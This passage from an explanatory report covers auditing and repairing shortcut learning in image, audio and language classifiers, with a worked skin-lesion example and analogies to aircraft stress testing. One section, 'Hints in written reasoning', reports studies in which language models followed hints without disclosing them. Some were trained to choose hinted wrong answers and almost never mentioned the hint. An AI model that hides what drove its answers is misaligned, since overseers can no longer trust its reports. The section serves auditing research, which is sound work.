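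To imitate an auditor who doesn't know about the tag, the researchers also compared heat maps for images without it. With three of the four methods, the maps from a model that relied on the tag were only weakly similar to those from a normal model, scoring 0.32 to 0.42. This difference fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the maps gave no warning. But an auditor would need a normal copy of the model to see the difference, and an image without a tag can't show that the tag is the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, also compares models with and without the shortcut, although an auditor usually has only one model.

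Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps, but it can't reveal a concept that the user hasn't thought of.

Finally, 200 people rated, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings.

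| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, shortcut | Warning, normal model | Warning, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been warned, explanations lowered the rating of the model with the shortcut from 4 to 3. That suggests some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV gave the model a median rating below 3.

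### Putting a sound into words

A person who looks at a heat map has to work out what the highlighted part contains. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, automated this step for sounds:

1. Divide a clip into pieces a tenth of a second long, mask different combinations of them, and estimate which pieces affect the classifier's output most.
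2. Keep the most important tenth of the clip and silence the rest.
3. Ask six audio-language models to describe what remains.
4. Have a language model look through the descriptions of 30 clips per class for concepts that recur in that class but not in others. Keep a concept if the descriptions from at least three of the six models support it.

The test used five target sounds, each paired in the training data with a second sound. Each score is the average of the classifier's recall on the target and its recall on everything else. The last column shows how many of the six models supported the concept.

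| Target and planted sound | Score with planted sound | Score without it | Concept found for planted sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" (5 of 6) |
| Car and male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech" (5 of 6) |
| Liquid and female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" (4 of 6) |
| Bird and wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" (3 of 6) |
| Dog and clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

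The drop in the first four rows is statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that the classifiers had learnt four of the five shortcuts. Their method named three of these clearly and described the fourth, wind, only vaguely. It produced no false positives, as no planted sound appeared among the concepts for the dog classifier or for five classifiers trained without the planted sounds.

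That count covers only the planted sounds. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the method also reported "beep" and "explosion". The researchers think the "beep" was music that the masking had cut off abruptly, and the "explosion" was applause that the audio-language models had mislabeled. An auditor who didn't know what to expect would have to investigate both.

The method may also have given some correct answers just because the planted sounds were common in the clips. If a clip is full of laughter, a description of any tenth of it may mention laughter, whether or not the classifier relied on the laughter. The dog classifier is some evidence against this, since its training clips contained clocks and the method didn't report one, but a ticking clock is easier to miss than laughter. Describing random tenths of the same clips would show how often a planted sound is mentioned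 by chance.

### Features inside the network

Other methods look for readable features in the network's internal activity. Each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers, x, and a single number in it rarely corresponds to anything a person can name. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x = Σ f_i v_i + b + ε.

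Here v_i is a pattern, called a feature, and f_i is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that ε accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in their autoencoders, so an audit that looks only at the features could miss part of a shortcut.

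The SHIFT method estimates how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero. A person then looks at the texts that activate the most influential features and decides which of them are irrelevant to the task. Setting those features to zero gives an edited classifier, which the developer can train further.

The researchers tested SHIFT on a classifier that used the small language model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so reweighting the examples could not have separated gender from profession. The researchers found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. They tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

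| Classifier | Correct profession | Answers matching gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After SHIFT, the classifier's answers matched gender only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Retraining brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data. The researchers also tried the method with individual neurons, but could interpret almost none of them.

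This is strong evidence that removing readable features can remove a shortcut, but weaker evidence that a person could discover an unknown shortcut this way, because the researchers who judged the features had built the data set and already knew that gender was the shortcut. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who knew about the possible signals did better with at least one kind of explanation.

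Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and repeated the experiment on Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B. Removing the selected features improved the biased classifiers on both. But the judge often gave a feature the lowest score for a concept that it was related to. Its agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, even after the researchers had adjusted the instructions. They measured success as

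S = (A_edited − A_original) / (A_ideal − A_original),

where each A is an accuracy on balanced data and the ideal classifier is trained directly on the intended label. For the biographies in the table, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, so it closed 86% of the gap.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, adopted an automated version of this score. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends against using it to evaluate autoencoders. When 500 features were removed, the score fell as the four autoencoders trained for longer, and for two of them it also fell when ten were removed. On artificial data with known features, better autoencoders tended to score worse when the test removed many features. For one standard autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, removing ten features closed 17% of the gap and removing 500 closed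 35%. This test used different data and a different way of choosing features from the original experiment.

The biography result still holds because it depends on the classifier's accuracy on balanced data, not on a ranking of autoencoders. But a developer can't rely on this benchmark to choose an autoencoder, and has to check each edited classifier on examples where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

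### Hints in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to explain the answer in plain words. To test whether it does, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding an irrelevant hint the second time, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

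In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the influence of such a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues used six kinds of hint and found that R1 disclosed the hints it used 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. The two results for R1 suggest that the disclosure rate depends heavily on which hints are used and what counts as disclosure.

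Chen, Benton and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer a hint pointed to. The models learnt to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Following the hint here is closer to an ordinary shortcut, since the models learnt it in training.

These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not apply to current ones. An auditor has good reason to test any irrelevant cue that appears in the reasoning, but the model may also have used cues that don't appear there. Models can also write about evidence they never had, and some have described images that nobody had uploaded.

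### From explanation to experiment

An explanation is most useful as a source of hypotheses, which the auditor then tests by intervening on the input. For an image classifier, the procedure could be:

1. Compute heat maps for a random sample of right and wrong decisions in each class, and cluster them if there are too many to inspect.
2. Ask two people to describe separately what the images in each cluster have in common.
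3. Turn each description into a prediction that could fail, including the size of the effect that would matter.
4. Make the corresponding counterfactual edit, along with a neutral one, on photographs that played no part in suggesting the hypothesis.
5. Compare the result with the specification.

Suppose that the heat maps for the invented skin-lesion classifier highlight the corners of many photographs it calls malignant. The cause might be a date stamp, dark corners from a particular lens, or the ends of rulers. The auditor can test these explanations by removing the stamp, brightening the corners or erasing the ruler, and checking which edit changes the classifier's output. If none does, the auditor should doubt the heat maps before concluding that the classifier relies on the corners.

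This order is worth the extra time when nobody knows which cue to suspect, for example when a classifier does badly at a new clinic for no obvious reason. It would waste time for the ruler, because the specification already forbids relying on it, so the auditor can go straight to the edit. Heat maps are also a poor choice for cues that affect the whole image, such as blur or a camera's colour tint. For those, it makes more sense to compare results between cameras or alter the tint directly.

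If the search finds nothing, the auditor needs to know how likely it was to find a shortcut if one existed. To test this, the developer can plant a tag in a copy of the training data, train a second classifier on it, and confirm by editing that this classifier relies on the tag. A colleague who doesn't know about the tag then carries out the first two steps. If the colleague misses it, finding nothing in the real classifier is only weak evidence that it has no shortcut. This test requires an extra training run, which is practical for a skin-lesion classifier but perhaps not for a large language model.

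## Repairing the model and testing it again

The hypothetical skin-lesion classifier failed both requirements in its specification. It missed too many cancers photographed without a ruler, and adding a ruler changed its predictions far more than adding a neutral object did. The right repair depends on whether the developer knows the cue, has recorded which photographs contain it, and can still change the data or the model. Changing the data is usually the best first step, because a model gains nothing from relying on a ruler that no longer predicts the label.

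### Changing the data

The developer can collect more photographs of the underrepresented combinations. In the 10,000 training photographs, 60% of the cancers and 10% of the benign lesions have a ruler beside them. To make those proportions equal, the developer would need 10,000 more benign lesions with rulers or 10,000 more cancers without them. Photographing every new lesion twice, once with a ruler and once without, is much easier because it requires no rare patients. But the old photographs still contain the correlation, so the new pairs only weaken it unless the developer trains on the pairs alone.

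The developer can also remove the cue by cropping or erasing the rulers. If erasing leaves a smooth patch of skin, the patch predicts cancer as well as the ruler did, so the developer should erase similar patches in photographs that never had a ruler. Clinics must then process their own photographs the same way. Cropping and erasing won't work for a camera's traces, which can be spread across the whole image.

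If the developer can't collect or edit photographs, they can still remove the correlation by rebalancing the existing ones. Each group's weight is the number of photographs it would contain if rulers and cancer were unrelated, divided by the number it does contain.

| Group | Photographs | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 1,200 | 400 | 0.33 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 800 | 1,600 | 2.00 |
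| Benign, ruler | 800 | 1,600 | 2.00 |
| Benign, no ruler | 7,200 | 6,400 | 0.89 |

With these weights, 20% of lesions are malignant whether or not there is a ruler, so the ruler's utility is zero. The developer could instead prune the data to 800 photographs per group, but this would discard 6,800 of the 10,000 and raise the share of cancers from 20% to 50%, so the developer would have to reset the threshold for a malignant verdict. Weighting keeps every photograph, but counting 800 cancers twice adds no new examples of cancer.

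Both methods require a record of which photographs contain rulers. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites earlier work suggesting that balancing only the labels can also help the worst groups. Balancing the labels may be worth trying when nobody has recorded the groups, but it doesn't remove the correlation in the invented data, where the odds ratio would stay at 13.5.

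### Minimising the largest group loss

A developer who knows the groups can also change what training minimises. Ordinary training reduces the average loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the labels. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, reduces the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g.

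In the cow and camel example, ordinary training selects the model that relies on the background, even though it misclassifies every animal in the wrong scenery. Group DRO selects the model that relies on shape, which is right 90% of the time in every group, although its average accuracy is 5 points lower.

In practice, the algorithm trains on all the groups at once and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. It can also add C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples, where C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 1, this adds 0.1 to the loss of a group of 100 examples and 0.01 to that of a group of 10,000, so small groups get more weight.

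Researchers often test such methods on Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can do well by recognising the background. The mismatched groups, such as waterbirds over land, matter most.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that Group DRO fails if a developer simply applies it to a large network. Such a network can fit every training example, which brings even the largest group loss close to zero, although the network may still do badly on new examples from the small groups. The researchers prevented this by penalising large weights more heavily than usual or stopping training early. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks (Waterbirds, photographs of celebrities and sentence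 pairs), and average accuracy stayed high. The conditions were favourable, since the researchers knew the cue in advance and had a group label for every training example.

### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* (2021) addresses the case where nobody has labelled the groups in the training data. The method has three steps:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, with enough regularisation to keep it from memorising the data.
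2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model from the start, giving those examples more weight.

The errors can substitute for group labels because a model that relies on a shortcut makes most of its errors where the shortcut fails. In the first test of the invented classifier, 112 of the 160 errors were cancers without a ruler or benign lesions with one, although these made up 16% of the photographs. If the training errors followed the same pattern, most of the extra weight placed on them would go to these two groups, but some would go to mislabelled photographs, which also tend to be counted as errors.

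The first step needs care because a network may make no training errors to list. Delzer and Bender trained nine networks on data with strong spurious correlations, and seven of them classified every training image correctly, including those that contradicted the correlation. On new images, one of those seven classified only 1% of the images in its worst group correctly.

### Retraining the last layer

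Deep Feature Reweighting changes much less of the model. Most image networks can be divided into a large part that turns the image into a list of features, z, and a final layer that adds them up with weights w to give a score, w·z + b. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes training the whole network normally, then keeping the features and fitting a new final layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this second stage as a logistic regression on the network's features.

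Suppose a network's features include the background and the shape of the animal, and its last layer uses the weights from the cow and camel rule, 2.94 for the background and 2.20 for the shape. In a set where the background no longer predicts the label, the best weights are 0 and 2.20. The network already had the shape feature, but the old last layer gave the background more weight, so the background determined the prediction when the two conflicted.

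Retraining the last layer works only if the legitimate feature reaches it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard key attributes in earlier layers. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all the layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

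A clinic that has bought a finished classifier may be able only to restrict its use, not retrain it, and the obvious restriction can be the wrong one. In the invented example, forbidding rulers would make the unrepaired classifier miss more cancers, and requiring a ruler beside every lesion would cause many more false alarms.

### Who has to label the groups

The methods differ in how many examples someone must label by group. Most also need group labels in the validation set, the data the developer uses to choose between versions of a model.

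| Method | Group labels for training | Group labels for choosing a version |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing by group | Every example | Yes |
| Group DRO | Every example | Yes |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | A small balanced set | Yes |
| Just Train Twice | None | Usually, for a smaller set |

A developer who chooses a version by average accuracy may pick one that relies on the shortcut. One of Delzer and Bender's uncorrected networks scored 97.5% on its validation images, which contained the same correlation as the training data, but 1.8% on its worst test group.

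For text, automatic rules such as those in UNMASK can supply the groups. For images, Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them by clustering heat maps. They got usable labels for only five of their nine data sets, even though they already knew what the cue was. In the worst case, only 20% of the images that the clustering assigned to a small group belonged there.

### Eight examples per group

Delzer and Bender's comparison, published in April 2026, is a severe test of these methods. The tasks included recognising smiles, cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, and the maturity of ovarian follicles. In eight of the nine data sets, each group that contradicted the correlation had only eight training images and two validation images. Delzer and Bender trained one network per data set and applied five repairs to it.

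Two of the repairs first find the direction in the network's internal activity that separates images with the cue from images without it. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. The fifth repair, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), edits images until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If the teacher thinks it hasn't, the edited image goes into the training data with its original label. This gives the network new examples of the missing combinations without needing group labels.

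The table gives worst-group accuracy in the tests. The first column is the average over all nine data sets, and the second is for a version of the tissue images in which only one group was rare.

| Repair | Average of nine | Tissue images | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 42.1% | 48.1% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 36% | 60.5% | 70.8% |
| Group DRO | 48% | 75.6% | 66.7% |
| P-ClArC | 48% | 65.3% | 66.7% |
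| RR-ClArC | 61% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| CFKD | 63% | 36.2% | 66.7% |

CFKD did best on average, but on these tissue images it made the model perform worse on its worst group. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because judging an edited picture of tissue takes an expert.

The ranking favours CFKD in several ways. Bender was the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced it. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods never received. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to correct one that was already trained. Deep Feature Reweighting works best with images the network hasn't seen, but here it reused training images. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed very little.

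Deep Feature Reweighting performed best on the follicle data, where every group had at least 93 training images. Its lead is small, since with only about 150 test images, 4 points may amount to a single follicle. But its improvement over the uncorrected network suggests that the method's poor average is due more to a shortage of images than to the method itself.

Two validation images per group are also too few for choosing between versions. A version that is right about 40% of a group has a 16% chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 such versions and their errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will get both right. The risk is greater for methods with many settings, because the developer has more versions to choose from. Moving some of the rare images from training to validation would make the choice more reliable but leave even fewer to learn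 from, so with groups this small the developer needs more data.

### When more images are available

The results differ when the small groups contain more examples. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares repairs on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans. In the training data, the cue matched the label in 95% of cases. The cue was pen-stroke thickness for the digits, the patient's sex for the X-rays and an artificial noise pattern for the retinal scans. The X-rays came from a collection of about 100,000 training images, so the 5% of cases in which the cue didn't match the label gave the networks far more than eight examples.

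They rebalanced the data by repeating images from the rare combinations. They also tried several methods that split the network's internal summary of an image into one part for the diagnosis and one for the cue. These methods minimise

L_task + λ D(z₁, z₂),

where L_task is the ordinary loss for predicting both the diagnosis and the cue, D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other, and λ sets how much that matters. The table shows two choices of D, distance correlation and an estimate of mutual information. The AUCs come from test images in which the relation between cue and label was reversed.

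| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retinas | Training time for X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 minutes |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 minutes |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 minutes |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 minutes |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 minutes |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with a separation of the two parts gives the best models, better than rebalancing alone. The retina results support this, but for the X-rays the difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is much smaller than the variation between training runs, so essentially all of the improvement came from rebalancing. Rebalancing also raised the AUC on the ordinary test images from 0.79 to 0.88, which shows that a repair needn't reduce average performance.

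The rebalanced X-ray network still contained information about the patient's sex. A simple classifier could infer sex from the diagnostic part of the summary with 67% accuracy, compared with 54% after distance correlation was added and 50% for guessing. The two networks had nearly the same AUC, so information about a cue inside a network is weak evidence that the network relies on it. If a developer has group labels and hundreds of examples in each group, rebalancing is a sensible first attempt, and more complicated methods should be used only if they perform better.

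### Choosing a training method for language models

The choice of training method also matters for language models, which developers adjust after the main training to make them more useful. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods for this adjustment. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from answers marked good or bad.

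The researchers planted misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. They trained 162 models, one for each combination of these two rates, three sizes of Llama model, nine data sets and three methods. Each cell in the table shows average accuracy at 10% and then at 90%.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, good answers contain certain words | 55.1 → 56.7% | 77.5 → 78.1% | 80.2 → 80.7% |
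| Arithmetic, all answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3% | 78.7 → 77.9% | 80.0 → 75.1% |
| Questions about a document, good answers contain certain words | 46.6 → 46.9% | 30.5 → 30.7% | 31.1 → 30.6% |
| Questions about a document, good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8% | 30.9 → 28.4% | 30.7 → 20.0% |

No method performed best throughout. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in arithmetic and that SFT is stronger on questions about documents. But most of the gaps between methods already existed when only 10% of the examples contained the pattern, and in the two rows about certain words, the pattern made almost no difference to any method. Those gaps therefore reflect how well each method suits the task more than how well it resists shortcuts. A planted pattern did the clearest damage in the last row, where SFT lost 36 points and DPO lost less than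 3.

Even that comparison is uneven, because SFT made three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at about a seventh of that rate. Models trained with DPO may have learned less of the bad pattern simply because the training changed them less. Two of the three instruction-following tasks add little evidence, because most models scored close to zero on them at both levels.

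### How a repair can fail

Suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely on another. Suppose that in the cow and camel photographs, a green tint over the whole picture matches the background in 97% of cases and is otherwise unrelated to the animal. While the background is visible, the tint adds no information about the animal, so its weight in the best rule is zero. If the developer blanks out the backgrounds but leaves the tint on the animals, the tint still matches the label in 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 92.3% of cases. Its weight becomes ln(0.923/0.077) = 2.48, higher than the shape's 2.20. The new model passes every test of the background but still follows the tint when the tint and the shape conflict.

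Müller and Berens warn of this, drawing on the study of COVID-19 classifiers by DeGrave and colleagues. Delzer and Bender sometimes found likely substitutes in their own data when they clustered heat maps to look for the cues they had planned. These included a black bar across some tissue images and the colour behind people's heads. Balancing the data by hospital or gender would not necessarily have removed either. After a repair, a developer should therefore repeat the audit for every forbidden input, including those the first model ignored.

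A repair can also destroy useful information. P-ClArC assumes that the cue and the legitimate features occupy separate directions in the network's activity. If they overlap, removing the cue also damages the legitimate features. In Müller and Berens's X-ray experiment, a repair based on a third measure of dependence, maximum mean discrepancy, reduced the AUC on ordinary images from 0.79 to 0.74 and raised it on reversed images only from 0.46 to 0.49. Comparing the repaired model with the original on ordinary cases will show such a loss.

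The developer can also tune the model to the audit until its results no longer show how the model will perform on new photographs. Suppose 20 versions of a classifier each have a 75% chance of finding any given cancer in a group, and the developer tests them all on the same 160 photographs of cancers from that group. If their errors are independent, the best version will typically score about 81% by luck. Tests that use edited photographs have a similar weakness. A model trained on photographs with one design of ruler pasted in may learn to ignore that design and still react to others. The final test should therefore use new photographs and rulers of a new design, and the developer should run it only after choosing a version.

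### The second test

Suppose the developer of the invented classifier retrains it with the weights from the table and tests it on 2,000 new photographs, with the same group sizes as before.

| Group | Right | Accuracy | Accuracy before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 204 of 240 | 85% | 95% |
| Malignant, no ruler | 128 of 160 | 80% | 60% |
| Benign, ruler | 144 of 160 | 90% | 70% |
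| Benign, no ruler | 1,350 of 1,440 | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| All | 1,826 of 2,000 | 91.3% | 92% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, far more than chance could easily explain. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, which is well within the margin of error. The model became less accurate on the groups that used to benefit from the shortcut, as expected, because the ruler no longer helps it classify them.

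The gain is larger at clinics with other habits. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of them with cancer, a clinic that never uses rulers would miss 40 cancers instead of 80, but its false alarms would rise from 20 to 50. A clinic that measures every lesion would have 80 false alarms instead of 240, but would miss 30 cancers instead of 10. Accuracy across all three kinds of clinic would range from 89% to 91.3%, compared with 75% to 92% before. These figures again assume that accuracy within each group is the same at every clinic.

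The ruler's effect beyond the neutral edit has fallen from 18 percentage points to 2, which is the limit in the specification. If the developer again edited 400 photographs, those 2 points are a difference of only eight verdicts. Even in the most favourable case, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 3.4 points, so the true effect could well be above the limit.

The classifier still narrowly misses the other requirement, a lower confidence limit of at least 75%. It found 128 of 160 cancers, which puts the limit at about 73%. It would have had to find about 131 to pass. If it really does find 80% of cancers without a ruler, a test with about 300 of them would typically be just enough to bring the limit up to 75%. The developer has to fix the number of cancers in advance, because someone who keeps adding photographs until the limit passes 75% will eventually get a lucky result.

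The developer also has to repeat the comparison between cameras. The new weights balanced the training data only for rulers, so any correlation between camera type and cancer may still be there.

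## Deciding on release and what aircraft stress tests can teach

The invented skin-lesion classifier is now close to both of its pass marks, and someone has to decide whether clinics may use it. Aircraft engineers face a similar decision with every new design. They can't fly an airliner through every storm it might meet in 30 years, so they load a few specimens on the ground, to levels they set beforehand, and infer how the rest will behave. Some of their practices suit a classifier well, but others work only because engineers understand metal far better than anyone understands a neural network.

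### Limit load and ultimate load

Limit load is the largest load that engineers expect a structure to meet in service, for instance in a violent gust. Ultimate load is limit load multiplied by a safety factor, which the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) normally sets at 1.5 for large airliners (section 25.303). Under section 25.305, the structure may bend at limit load but must not suffer harmful permanent deformation. At ultimate load it may stay bent, but it must hold for at least three seconds without failing. Both sections were still in eCFR's *Title 14*, the government's online edition of the rules, in July 2026.

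If engineers expect an aircraft part to carry at most 100 tonnes, it must carry 100 tonnes without bending permanently and 150 tonnes for three seconds without breaking. The margin covers what the calculations leave out, such as a weak batch of metal or a gust worse than any on record.

The manufacturer has to show this for every critical loading condition, including steep turns and hard landings. Testing a complete airframe in each condition would be impractical, so much of the proof is calculation. Section 25.307 (current text in CustomsMobile's *§ 25.307*) allows structural analysis only where experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. For anything else, the manufacturer must test to loads high enough to verify how the structure behaves up to the levels in section 25.305. According to guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the basic intent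 of this rule has not changed since the early 1940s.

How much a manufacturer tests depends on how much experience it has. Mark Jenks, who led development of the Boeing 787, told Hoversten, a magazine editor, that the company had less experience with composite wings than with metal ones, so it planned more testing. FlightGlobal describes one of those tests, on a 50-foot section of wing. Boeing raised the load in 10% steps to limit load and then to 130% of it, then increased it steadily until the structure broke, somewhere beyond 150%. The test was meant to check the company's calculations as well as the wing.

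### Two failures just below the target

On 14 January 1995, Boeing pulled the wings of a 777 upwards until they snapped. They had bent about 25 feet by then, and Aviation Week reported that they broke about where the engineers had forecast. Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995* gives the breaking load as 154% of the maximum expected in service.

The Airbus A380 did slightly worse in February 2006. AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports that the wings held limit load, but both cracked between the engines at the same moment, about 3% short of ultimate load. A Boeing 777X fuselage also failed early, in September 2019. The Columbian reports that bending crushed its underside just behind the wing, and the pressurised cabin tore open.

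| Test | Failure, as a multiple of limit load | Share of ultimate load | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 777 wings | 1.54 | 103% | Passed |
| A380 wings | About 1.45 | 97% | Company ruled out a second test |
| 777X fuselage | 1.48 | 99% | Press expected proof by analysis |

According to Flight International, Noel Forgeard, who jointly ran Airbus's parent company, told reporters that the A380 test would not be repeated, although the wing might need minor local reinforcement. European and US regulators certified the aircraft that December.

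The case for this, which can look like leniency towards a large manufacturer, is that the test showed where the wing gave way and at what load, so engineers could calculate how much reinforcement that area needed. Airbus also said that its calculations had predicted the point of failure to within 3%, but an error of 3% is also what made the wing fail the test. AINonline suggests that earlier efforts to save weight had left no margin for such an error.

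### Repeated loads and the flight envelope

A structure can survive ultimate load once and still break after thousands of ordinary flights, because small cracks grow each time the load comes and goes. Engineers test for this weakness, called fatigue, by simulating repeated flights on a complete airframe. Boeing (1997) put a 777 through 120,000 simulated flights, which it equated to 60 years of service, in a little over two years.

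The company is now testing the 777-9 for the same number of flights. According to Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026), the airframe had passed 63,000 simulated flights by July, at about 160 a day, so the test has roughly another year to run. Most of these are short hops in calm weather, and a few reproduce long flights through thunderstorms over mountains. The mix reflects how often an airline would meet each type of flight. Before loading the whole airframe, engineers tested thousands of small material samples, then parts, then assemblies. Boeing says the results so far match expectations, but its account does not include the measurements.

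Flight tests also proceed in steps. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres within which an aircraft may fly. Test pilots begin well inside its expected limits and move outwards a little at a time. After each step, engineers compare the measured loads and vibrations with their predictions and approve the next step only if the two agree. An unexpected vibration stops the programme even if nothing has broken.

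A hospital could introduce a classifier in much the same way. It would first run the classifier without showing doctors the verdicts, then use it at one clinic with familiar cameras, and only later extend it to other clinics. This helps only if the developer has written down the results expected at each step, because otherwise nobody can tell which results are surprising.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. In January 1954, one broke up near the island of Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing 35 people. Airlines grounded the fleet while de Havilland modified everything it suspected, including the wings, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples after 900 pressurised flights, killing 21.

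De Havilland had tested the cabin for fatigue, and its specimen had lasted 16,000 pressure cycles. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the difference largely to an earlier test of the same specimen. The regulations required a cabin to withstand 1.33 times its working pressure, but De Havilland wanted to be safer, so it had pressurized this fuselage section to twice the working pressure before using it for the fatigue test.

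Kobayashi and Terada explain why this mattered in *Mid-air Explosion of Comet I over the Mediterranean Sea*. Stress concentrated at the windows' nearly square corners, and at double pressure the metal there stretched permanently. When the pressure dropped, the surrounding metal left the stretched area in compression. Each later cycle had to overcome that compression before it could pull a crack open, so cracks grew more slowly. Comets in airline service were never subjected to double pressure, so they lacked this protection.

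Investigators then took a Comet that had made 1,230 pressurised flights, submerged it in a tank, and pumped water in and out of the cabin to simulate more flights. The cabin failed at the corner of a window after another 1,830 cycles, 3,060 in all.

The explanation is probably right, but the numbers alone don't prove it. The strengthened specimen lasted about five times as long as the aircraft in the tank. Engineers at the time expected the lives of supposedly identical structures under such high stress to differ by a factor of nine or more, so a single fivefold difference could be chance. The specimen also lasted 12 and 18 times as long as the two aircraft that crashed. Chance is a less likely explanation for those differences, although the first aircraft in a fleet to fail tends to be its weakest. The best support comes from the physics, as Kobayashi and Terada show a laboratory result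 in which occasional overloads made a specimen last four times as long.

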